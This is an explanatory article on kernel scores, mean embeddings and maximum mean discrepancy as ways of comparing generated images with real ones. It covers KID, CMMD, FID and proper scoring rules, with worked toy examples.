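# Kernel scores, mean embeddings and maximum mean discrepancy for comparing generated and real images

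## What does it mean to compare generated images with real ones as distributions?

A kernel score grades a probabilistic model against real observations using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. For an image generator, the score combines the average similarity of its images to one another with their average similarity to real images. Lower is better, and a generator scores low when its images resemble real ones without all resembling each other. Averaged over many real images, the score equals the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions, minus a term that depends only on the real images.

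Most people who work on image generation encounter this family of methods through two metrics, Kernel Inception Distance (KID) and CMMD. KID is a squared MMD with a cubic polynomial kernel, and CMMD is a squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel, multiplied by 1,000. Both compare features that a neural network extracts from each image, Inception-v3 for KID and CLIP for CMMD. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the metric they are usually compared with, also uses Inception-v3 but has no kernel.

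### A generator as a distribution

An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. It produces some kinds of picture often and others almost never, so it defines a probability distribution over images, P. Real images also have a distribution, Q, which depends on the mixture of places, cameras and photographers that produced the pictures of interest. We can't write Q down, so we use a reference set, a finite set of real images that we treat as a sample from Q. A common choice is the 10,000-image test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

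Comparing generated images with real ones would be simpler if we could always compute the probability that a generator assigns to a given photograph. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) lists autoregressive and diffusion models among those that allow this. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tells its images from real ones, don't provide this probability. Neither does a commercial product that returns only images.

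Even when a model's probabilities are available, they are an awkward measure for images. Heusel and colleagues (2017), who introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, object that the likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the real data and that single samples can dominate it. The usual measure averages the logarithm of the probability over real images, so one photograph with a probability near zero can give a very low score to a model that does well on all the others. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), who introduced KID in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, add that likelihood need not track the quality of the pictures.

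That leaves two sets of images to compare, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) states the problem as deciding, given observations from each of two distributions, whether the distributions differ. Someone comparing image generators usually already knows that the distributions differ and wants to know by how much.

### Why not compare the images one by one?

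A generator of bedroom pictures has no particular bedroom to reproduce, so there is no correct image to compare each output with. Each output could be compared with the closest real photograph instead, but a generator that produced the same convincing bedroom a thousand times would do well on this test while missing nearly all the variety in real bedrooms. This failure, called mode collapse, is a property of the whole collection and can't be detected from any single image.

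Judging generated images without any real ones fails in a different way. The Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses no real images. It is high when an image classifier is confident about each picture and the predicted classes vary a lot across pictures. Bińkowski and colleagues trained eight generators on bedroom photographs, and all eight scored higher (2.40 to 3.46) than real bedroom photographs (2.36), although higher is supposed to be better. The classifier had learned the object categories of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and these fit bedrooms badly. On KID, which does use real images and where lower is better, the real photographs scored 0.000 and the generators scored between 0.028 and 0.370.

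The comparison also depends on what "close" means for two images. Subtracting one image from the other pixel by pixel is a poor measure, because images that look alike can differ at every pixel. If a picture of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1), is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every pixel has changed by 1. A blank grey rectangle at 0.5 differs from the original by only 0.5 at every pixel, so it is closer to the original in pixel distance than the shifted stripes are. Bischoff and colleagues give the more natural example of a white dog and a black dog, which are far apart in pixel distance although both are dogs.

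The standard remedy is a feature network, a pretrained neural network that turns an image into a vector, called its features. In image networks, the early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and later ones to things like a dog's nose or an aeroplane's wing. FID and KID use Inception-v3, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and compare the 2,048 numbers per image from its last pooling layer, close to the output. This fixes the problem with the stripes and the dogs only to the extent that the network's features reflect what people care about, and different networks can rank the same generators differently. Some information is also lost, because two different images can have the same features, so from this point on the comparison is between distributions of feature vectors.

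### Kernels

A kernel k(x, y) takes two feature vectors and returns a number that measures their similarity. Three kernels matter most here, and the table gives their values for a toy case with two features per image, x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1).

| Kernel | Formula | k(x, x) | k(x, y) | k(y, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x \cdot y$ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cubic polynomial | $(x \cdot y / d + 1)^3$ | 42.9 | 42.9 | 216 |
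| Gaussian, σ = 1 | $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | same | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching features, and d is the number of features (2 in the toy case, 2,048 in KID). Kernel values don't always match the everyday meaning of "similarity". In the first two rows, the linear and cubic kernels rate x as similar to y as it is to itself, because their values grow with the lengths of the vectors. The Gaussian kernel is closer to everyday usage, since identical items get 1 and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. In the last two rows, the same pair is almost unrelated at σ = 1 and nearly identical at σ = 5.

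The cubic kernel has no bandwidth to tune, which is part of why Bińkowski and colleagues chose it for KID. They also wanted a kernel unlike the ones their own generators had trained against, since a generator might otherwise score well simply because training and evaluation used similar kernels.

Not every plausible-looking similarity function qualifies as a kernel. It has to be symmetric, and it has to be positive definite, a condition that a 2-by-2 table of similarities is enough to illustrate. Suppose two images a and b each have similarity 1 to themselves and similarity s to each other:

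$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Positive definiteness requires that the sum c₁² + 2s·c₁c₂ + c₂² is never negative for any weights c₁ and c₂, and that the same holds for the corresponding sum over any larger set of images. The sum is never negative when s = 0.5, but when s = 1.2, the weights 1 and −1 give 1 − 2.4 + 1 = −0.4. With these weights, the sum is k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b), the squared distance between a and b that the kernel implies, which can't be negative.

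*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016), a long review of the field, recalls the classical result that for every positive definite kernel k there is a map φ into another space such that k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. For example, the kernel (x · y)² on vectors with two entries has the map φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). For the x and y of the table, the kernel gives 5² = 25. Computing φ first gives φ(x) = (1, 4, 2√2) and φ(y) = (9, 1, 3√2), whose inner product is also 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. Using the kernel gives the same number without computing φ, which is useful when φ has thousands of entries, or infinitely many, as it does for the Gaussian kernel.

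One version of φ works for every kernel. Hold x fixed and let the other argument vary. The result is a function, k(x, ·), whose value at any point is that point's similarity to x. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Its inner product has what mathematicians call the reproducing property:

$$f(x) = \langle f, k(x, \cdot) \rangle$$

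The value of a function f at x is the inner product of f with k(x, ·), the function that belongs to x. For example, suppose k(a, a) = k(b, b) = 1, k(a, b) = 0.5 and f = 2k(a, ·) − k(b, ·). Then f(a) = 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and f(b) = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. If f is the function k(y, ·) of some image y, the same rule gives ⟨k(y, ·), k(x, ·)⟩ = k(x, y), so the kernel value of two images is the inner product of their functions.

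A feature network turns each image into a vector, and the kernel turns that vector into a point in the RKHS, a space with distances and averages. The average of all the points from one distribution is also a point in this space, called the distribution's mean embedding. MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID takes a different route from the feature vectors to a number. Heusel and colleagues begin from the fact that two distributions are equal when enough functions have the same average under both. Polynomials of the features would do, but there are infinitely many, so "for practical reasons" they stop at the first two kinds of average, the mean and the covariance (how much each feature varies, and how the features vary together). They then treat each set of features as if it came from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance,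 and take the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians. With means μ and covariance matrices C,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_P + C_Q - 2\,(C_P C_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the generated images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature and the real ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 3, FID is 1 + 4 = 5.

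To test FID, the same authors damaged images with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and mixed ImageNet pictures into a set of celebrity faces. FID rose steadily as the damage increased. They report that the Inception Score tracked the damage less consistently, but Bińkowski and colleagues ran similar tests and found it more consistent, so the result may depend on details of the set-up.

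FID's weak point is that it treats Inception features as Gaussian. These features are never negative, and typically about 2% of them are exactly zero, so they can't be Gaussian. FID also measures only differences in mean and covariance. For example, a feature that is 0 for half the images and 2 for the other half has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the FID between it and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation is zero. KID's cubic kernel also detects differences in skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, and the Gaussian kernel detects differences beyond these.

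### Two histories

Kernel scores came out of weather forecasting, among other places. A forecaster who gives a probability distribution for tomorrow's temperature can be scored once the temperature is known, but a badly designed score gives her a reason to report something other than what she believes. A scoring rule is proper if she expects her best score when she reports the distribution she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea at least to Good in 1952 and the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

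The logarithmic score, the classic proper scoring rule, depends only on the probability density at the value that occurred. A forecaster who put all her probability near 21 degrees gets no credit for being close when the thermometer reads 22. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) showed how to build proper scores that take distance into account, using negative definite kernels, a class of functions that behave like distances. Any positive definite kernel k gives one, k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y), which is the squared distance in the RKHS. Gneiting and Raftery noted a connection to a metric that Eaton, Giovagnoli and Sebastiani studied in 1996. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) credits Dawid (2007) with the name "kernel scores".

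Machine learning researchers arrived at nearly the same formula while working on the two-sample problem. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) proposed two tests whose statistic is the distance between the means of two samples in an RKHS. The full treatment followed in 2012. Its examples include checking whether gene-expression measurements from two laboratories can be analysed together and finding which columns of two databases hold the same kind of entry, but none involve generating images. The closest earlier method it cites, from Anderson and colleagues in 1994, estimated a smooth density from each sample and compared the densities.

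In 2015 Li and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues independently used the test statistic as a training objective, adjusting a generator until the MMD between its images and real ones was small. They used a fixed kernel on raw pixels or, in some versions, on the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images. These methods worked poorly on complex natural images. Bińkowski and colleagues explain that pixel distances mean little for such images and that a generator can learn to exploit weaknesses in a fixed representation.

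Forecasters and machine learning researchers had meanwhile been studying the same property under two names. Forecasters wanted scores that are strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Machine learning researchers wanted kernels that are characteristic, meaning that different distributions never share a mean embedding. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, proved that the two conditions are equivalent for bounded kernels. A year later, KID used MMD for measurement again, rather than for training, and computed it on Inception features instead of pixels. CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses MMD for measurement, but with a different network and kernel.

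## How does a mean embedding turn two image collections into one distance?

The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of the functions k(x, ·) over images x from P:

$$\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,k(x, \cdot)\,]$$

Its value at an image t, μ_P(t), is the average similarity between t and the images in P.

Suppose every image shows a cat, a dog or a car. Two images of the same type have similarity 1, a cat and a dog have similarity 0.5, and a car has similarity 0 to both animals. Half of the real images are cats and half are dogs, so their distribution is Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the order cat, dog, car. Generator A makes only cats, so its distribution is (1, 0, 0). Generator B has the distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so it makes the right share of cats but replaces half the dogs with cars.

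The mean embedding of the real images at a cat is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. We compute the other values the same way.

| Mean embedding | at a cat | at a dog | at a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Generator A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Generator B | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

### Averages as inner products

The mean embedding is useful because it gives the average of any function f in the RKHS:

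$$\langle f, \mu_P \rangle = \langle f, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[k(x,\cdot)] \rangle = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\langle f, k(x,\cdot)\rangle = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)]$$

The first step writes out the definition, the second moves the average outside the inner product, and the third uses the reproducing property. For a finite set of images, the second step follows from linearity. For a general distribution, it also requires that k(x, x) isn't too large on average, which is always true of the Gaussian kernel because k(x, x) = 1.

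Muandet and colleagues describe this as a reproducing property for expectations. For a function f in the RKHS, the inner product with k(x, ·) gives the value of f at the image x, and the inner product with μ_P gives the average of f over the distribution P. If two distributions have the same mean embedding, every function in the RKHS has the same average under both.

The kernel determines which functions those are. With the linear kernel they are weighted sums of the features, so the mean embedding contains the same information as the average feature vector, or first moment. The kernel (x · y + 1)² adds the second moments, which are the averages of all products of two features, and (x · y + 1)³ adds the third moments, which are the averages of products of three.

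### The squared distance as three averages

The square of the MMD expands like any other squared distance:

$$\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 = \langle \mu_P, \mu_P \rangle + \langle \mu_Q, \mu_Q \rangle - 2\langle \mu_P, \mu_Q \rangle$$

Each inner product is an average of kernel values. Taking f = μ_P in the rule above and averaging over Q, the last one is the average of μ_P(y) over real images y. Since μ_P(y) is itself the average similarity between y and the generated images, the result is the average of k(x, y) over all pairs of one generated and one real image. The same argument applied to the other two gives

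$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,k(x, x')}_{\text{within the generated images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,k(y, y')}_{\text{within the real images}} - 2\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)}_{\text{across the two sets}}$$

where x and x' are independent images from P, and y and y' are independent images from Q. Nobody has to write down a function in the RKHS to compute this, because every term uses only kernel values of pairs.

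In the three-type example, two real images are the same type half the time and a cat and a dog the other half, so their average similarity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Two images from A are always both cats, so their average similarity is 1. An image from A is paired with a real cat half the time and a real dog the other half, so the average similarity between A and the real images is also 0.75.

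Two images drawn at random from B are of the same type with probability 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. They are a cat and a dog with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, and all other pairs have similarity 0. The average similarity within B is therefore 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each cat or dog in B has an average similarity of 0.75 to the real images, and each car has 0. Cats and dogs make up three quarters of B, so the average similarity between the two sets is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

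| Term | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Within the generated images | 1 | 0.5 |
| Within the real images | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Across the two sets | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Squared MMD | 1 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.75 − 1.125 = 0.125 |
| MMD | 0.5 | 0.354 |

A's images are more similar to the real ones than B's are (0.75 against 0.5625), but A is further away. A's images are all alike, and the first term adds more to its distance for this than never making a car takes away.

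When a generator replaces one type of image with another in a share m of all images, the squared MMD is m² times the squared distance between the two types in the RKHS. That squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 between a cat and a dog, and 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 between a dog and a car. The squared MMD is therefore 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 for A, which replaces half of all images with a fairly similar type, and 0.25² × 2 = 0.125 for B, which replaces a quarter with a very different one.

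So the ranking depends on how similar the kernel makes cats and dogs. If their similarity is s, A's squared MMD is 0.5 × (1 − s). B's stays at 0.125 because B has the right share of cats and its error involves only dogs and cars. When s is above 0.75, the order reverses and A ranks ahead of B. At s = 0.9, for example, A's squared MMD is only 0.05, even though A never generates dogs and B does.

### The largest gap between two averages

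The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from a different way of arriving at the same number. Take any function f that assigns a number to each image, such as a measure of how much the image resembles a car. Average it over the generated images and over the real ones, and take the difference. If the two distributions are the same, the difference is zero for every f, so a large difference for even one f means that the distributions differ. An integral probability metric is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class F can produce:

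$$\sup_{f \in F}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)]$$

The class has to be limited, because doubling f doubles the difference. It also has to be large enough to contain functions that detect the differences of interest and, as Muandet and colleagues note, small enough for a finite sample to give a good estimate. Different limits give different metrics. If f may take any values between −1 and 1, the result is the total variation distance. If f may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between its inputs, the result is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. For MMD, f must belong to the RKHS and have norm at most 1.

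Finding the best function is usually the hard part. Wasserstein GANs, for example, train a neural network to look for it. In an RKHS there is a formula, because the difference between the averages is an inner product:

$$\sup_{\lVert f \rVert \le 1} \langle f, \mu_P - \mu_Q \rangle = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert$$

The inner product of f with a fixed vector is largest when f points in the same direction as that vector. The best f is therefore μ_P − μ_Q divided by its length, and the difference it produces is that length, which is the MMD.

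An obvious choice for generator B is k(car, ·), which has norm 1 and equals 1 at cars and 0 at the other types. It averages 0.25 over B's images and 0 over the real ones, a difference of 0.25. The best function equals −0.35 at cats, −0.71 at dogs and 0.71 at cars, and gives a difference of 0.354, the square root of 0.125. The difference is larger because this function responds to the missing dogs as well as the extra cars.

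The limit on the norm also means that f(x) and f(y) can differ by at most the distance between x and y in the RKHS. In the example, f can differ by at most 1 between a cat and a dog, and by at most 1.41 between a cat and a car. So if a generator confuses two kinds of image that the kernel places close together, its MMD can't be large.

### The witness function

The function that produces the largest difference is called the witness function. Up to a scaling constant, its value at an image t is

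$$f^*(t) \propto \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[k(x, t)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[k(y, t)]$$

or the average similarity of t to the generated images minus its average similarity to the real ones. Positive values mark regions where the generator makes too many images, and negative values mark regions where it makes too few. The witness function is the part of the calculation that gives some idea of what is wrong with a generator, since the MMD itself is a single number.

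Subtracting rows in the first table gives the witness function for the example. For A, its values are 0.25 at cats, −0.25 at dogs and 0 at cars, which matches the surplus of cats and the shortage of dogs. For B, they are −0.125, −0.25 and 0.25. The value at cats is negative even though B makes the right share of them, because cats are half similar to dogs and B makes too few dogs. The witness function is a blurred version of the difference between the two distributions, and the kernel determines how far the blur spreads.

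Gretton and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance, so comparing those two statistics would not distinguish them. They estimated the witness function from 20,000 samples, using a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between, where the Gaussian density is higher.

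In *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) suggest using the witness function to choose which images to inspect, by finding the generated and real images where it is highest and lowest. They did this for a GAN trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that the GAN made too many slanted strokes and too few upright 1s. People would struggle to notice this by looking at samples, because each digit is plausible and only the proportions are off.

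How well the witness function locates a difference depends on the kernel's bandwidth. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) describes an experiment with two distributions of MNIST images that differ only in one small region. One Gaussian kernel had its bandwidth set by the median distance between images, a common default, which came to 92.9 per pixel. The other had a bandwidth of 25. The narrower kernel's witness function matched the true difference more closely, and the narrower kernel also separated the distributions better in a statistical test.

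### From features to images

KID and CMMD apply their kernels to feature vectors, but both can equally be treated as distances between distributions of images. If φ is the feature network and k is a kernel on its outputs, then

$$K(x, y) = k(\varphi(x), \varphi(y))$$

is a kernel on images. Sutherland and colleagues state the general fact: any function followed by a kernel is again a kernel on the function's inputs. Symmetry is immediate. For positive definiteness, the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over any set of images is the same as the sum of cᵢcⱼk(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)) over their feature vectors, and that can't be negative because k is a kernel. If two images have the same features, adding their weights together turns them into one point and the argument still holds.

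The results so far therefore apply directly to images. Each distribution of images has a mean embedding under K, and we can evaluate the witness function at any image by running that image through the network. Every function in the RKHS of K takes the same value on two images with the same features, so differences that the features don't capture are lost under K too.

The features and the kernel can each be replaced. *Gram-MMD* (2026), for example, keeps the squared MMD and the Gaussian kernel but applies them to vectors chosen to capture an image's texture. The table gives the settings for the two standard metrics.

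| | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Feature network | Inception-v3 | CLIP ViT-L/14@336px |
| Features | 2,048 numbers per image | a vector scaled to length 1 |
| Kernel | $(x \cdot y / d + 1)^3$ with d = 2,048 | $\exp(-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ with σ = 10 |
| Reported value | squared MMD | squared MMD × 1,000 |

### Kernel Inception Distance

Because KID's kernel is a polynomial, it is possible to say exactly which differences enter the distance. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, expand the cube and obtain

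$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{3}{d}\lVert \Delta m_1 \rVert^2 + \frac{3}{d^2}\lVert \Delta M_2 \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{d^3}\lVert \Delta M_3 \rVert^2$$

where m₁ is the average feature vector, M₂ and M₃ hold the second and third moments, and Δ is the difference between generated and real images. Each squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries.

Suppose there is a single feature (d = 1), which is 0 or 2 with equal probability in real images. In generated images it is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. Both distributions have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so FID is zero. Their second moments are also equal, at 2, but their third moments are 4 for the real images and 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 27 = 5.5 for the generated ones. The terms for the first two moments are therefore zero, and the squared MMD is (5.5 − 4)² = 2.25. The kernel values give the same result. Their average is 46.25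 between generated images, 32 between real images and 38 between a real and a generated image, and 46.25 + 32 − 2 × 38 = 2.25.

With 2,048 features, the three weights are about 0.0015, 0.0000007 and 0.0000000001. The second and third terms can still be large, because they sum squared differences over about 4 million entries in M₂ and 8.6 billion in M₃. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn against judging a metric's sensitivity from the weights alone, since the size of the features and the noise in a finite sample also matter.

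*SF-Flow* (2026), a method for generating scientific images, uses the squared MMD with KID's cubic kernel on Inception features during generation to keep a batch of images close to real ones. The generator must also follow maps that specify structures such as pores. If the maps specify more pores than the real images contain, reducing the MMD can push the batch towards too few pores, so the images match the reference set more closely but follow the user's maps less well.

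### CMMD

CLIP has an image network and a text network that were trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues chose it over Inception-v3 because Inception-v3 was trained on about a million ImageNet images in only 1,000 categories. They fixed the bandwidth σ at 10 after observing that its value did not much affect the overall trends. The factor of 1,000 only makes the values easier to read.

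Their argument for the Gaussian kernel, in *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, is that it is an infinite sum of polynomial kernels and so takes in moments of every order, whereas KID's kernel stops at the third. For vectors of length 1 and σ = 10, the sum is

$$k(x, y) = e^{-0.01}\left(1 + \frac{x \cdot y}{100} + \frac{(x \cdot y)^2}{20{,}000} + \frac{(x \cdot y)^3}{6{,}000{,}000} + \dots\right)$$

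All the orders are there, but the weights fall very quickly. Carrying the sum through the squared MMD and multiplying by 1,000 gives

$$\mathrm{CMMD} \approx 9.9\,\lVert \Delta m_1 \rVert^2 + 0.05\,\lVert \Delta M_2 \rVert^2 + \dots$$

CLIP features have length 1, so the squared difference in second moments is at most 2, and the number of entries can't make up for small weights as it could with KID. The second term adds at most 0.1 to CMMD, and all the later terms together add less than 0.001. Jayasumana and colleagues report CMMDs of 0.721 and 0.951 for two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model, so at least 85% of each value comes from the distance between the average CLIP vectors of the generated and real images.

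Radzikowski and Modrzejewski prove the general version of this. For a wide bandwidth σ, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is approximately the squared distance between the means divided by σ², and differences in covariance appear only in the next-order term. They did not test CMMD, but their result probably explains why Jayasumana and colleagues found that bandwidth seemed to matter so little. When the bandwidth is wide, changing σ mostly multiplies every value by the same constant.

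The kernel's width also limits the range of CMMD. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so with σ = 10 their similarity is never below exp(−4/200) ≈ 0.98. The squared MMD therefore can't exceed 2 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04, and CMMD can't go above about 40. The general limit for a Gaussian kernel is a squared MMD of 2, which would allow a CMMD of 2,000.

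## What is a kernel score, and how is it related to maximum mean discrepancy?

The kernel score is a scoring rule like those forecasters use. It grades a generator on one real image at a time, whereas squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two collections of images.

### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule S(P, y) turns a forecast P, which is a probability distribution, and an outcome y into a penalty. The forecaster has to commit to P before y happens. If she believes that y comes from the distribution Q, the penalty she expects is the average of S(P, y) over Q, which we can write as S(P, Q). Propriety then means that

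$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance. She announces a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is |p − y|, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises. It is 0.42 if she announces her true belief of 70% and 0.30 if she announces 100%, so this rule is improper. If the penalty is (p − y)², her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.30 at p = 1. This squared penalty is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of propriety.

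Training a generator can go wrong in the same way as the penalty |p − y|. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, consider a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time and a model that gives heads a probability θ. If the model is trained on one real flip at a time, the Wasserstein distance is |θ − y|, and training moves θ to 1 instead of 0.6. With six flips per step, θ settles at 2/3, which is closer but still wrong. They propose using the Cramér distance instead, which adds up the squared differences between two cumulative distribution functions. For a coin flip this is (θ − y)², and training on single flips moves θ to 0.6.

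Propriety determines which forecast scores best, but not how the others rank. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Changing the kernel can also change the ranking, as with generators A and B, which swap places when the kernel treats cats and dogs as similar enough.

### The kernel score

For a generator P and a real image y, the kernel score is

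$$S(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

where x and x' are independent images from P.

In the example with cats, dogs and cars, the first term is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.75 for a perfect generator, whose images have the same distribution as the real ones. The second term is twice the value of the generator's mean embedding at y.

| Generator | Score on a real cat | Score on a real dog | Average over real images |
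|---|---|---|---|
| A (only cats) | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 | 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 | −0.5 |
| B (cats, dogs and cars) | 0.5 − 2 × 0.625 = −0.75 | 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Perfect | 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.75 | 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.75 | −0.75 |

On a real cat, A scores better than the perfect generator. On a real dog, A loses more than it gained on the cat, and the perfect generator has the best average.

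Published versions of the formula give different numbers. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, use the one above. Steinwart and Ziegel use half of it, so A's average is −0.25. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, also halve it and then add ½k(y, y), which brings A's average to 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign, so that higher scores are better. Apart from the reversed sign, these differences don't affect which generator wins, because multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only on y changes every generator's result in the same way. Readers do need to check the formulas before comparing kernel scores from different papers.

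### The identity

Now average the kernel score over real images y from Q:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,S(P, y) &= \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y) \\
&= \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 - 2\langle \mu_P, \mu_Q \rangle \\
&= \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 - 2\langle \mu_P, \mu_Q \rangle + \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2 \\
&= \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2 \\
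&= \mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) - \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

The second line writes the averages as inner products, as in the expansion of squared MMD, and the third adds and subtracts ‖μ_Q‖² to complete the square.

In the example, ‖μ_Q‖² is the average similarity between two real images, 0.75. Adding it to the expected scores gives squared MMDs of −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25 for A, −0.625 + 0.75 = 0.125 for B and 0 for the perfect generator.

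Steinwart and Ziegel state the identity as a theorem, with an extra factor of 2 because their score is half as large. They require the average of √k(x, x) to be finite under both distributions. For KID's cubic kernel, this means that the features can't have too many extreme values. Images meet this condition because their pixel values have a limited range, which limits the features too.

The result also has a geometric interpretation. A real image y is the point k(y, ·) in the RKHS, and the kernel score is the squared distance from μ_P to that point, minus k(y, y). The expected score therefore depends on the generator only through the average squared distance from μ_P to the real images. The mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them, and the mean of the real images is μ_Q. For any other point, the average is larger by exactly that point's squared distance from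 the mean, which for μ_P is the squared MMD.

### What follows from the identity

The squared MMD is never negative and is zero when P = Q. The expected score therefore reaches its minimum, −‖μ_Q‖², there, so the kernel score is proper. It is strictly proper when the kernel is characteristic.

If every generator is compared with the same reference distribution, ‖μ_Q‖² is the same for all of them. The expected kernel score then ranks generators exactly as squared MMD does, and the difference between any two generators is the same under both measures. For A and B, that difference is 0.125.

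Changing a generator's parameters θ does not affect ‖μ_Q‖², so the expected score and the squared MMD have the same gradient with respect to θ. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that squared MMD is not strictly a proper score, since it needs several real samples, but that anyone who trains a generator with it is implicitly using a proper score.

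The expected score is an average over real images, so a training step can use a few real images, or even one, and still have the right gradient on average. Bellemare and colleagues argued this for the distance-based version of the score. Bińkowski and colleagues found that the argument assumed, without proving it, that derivatives and averages can be swapped, and they proved this for almost all feedforward networks in use. Their result covers a fixed feature network. If the features are learned from samples at the same time, the generator's gradients are biased relative to those from the best possible features, and Wasserstein GANs have the same problem.

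The score has no meaningful zero. We can't tell from B's expected score of −0.625 how far B is from perfect unless we also know that the best possible score is −0.75. Percentage differences between scores are misleading for the same reason. B's score is 25% lower than A's, but its squared MMD is 50% lower.

### Different reference sets

The best possible score, −‖μ_Q‖², depends on the reference distribution Q. Gruber and Buettner, following Dawid, call it the kernel entropy of Q. It is higher when the real images are more varied, so a varied reference set gives every generator a worse score.

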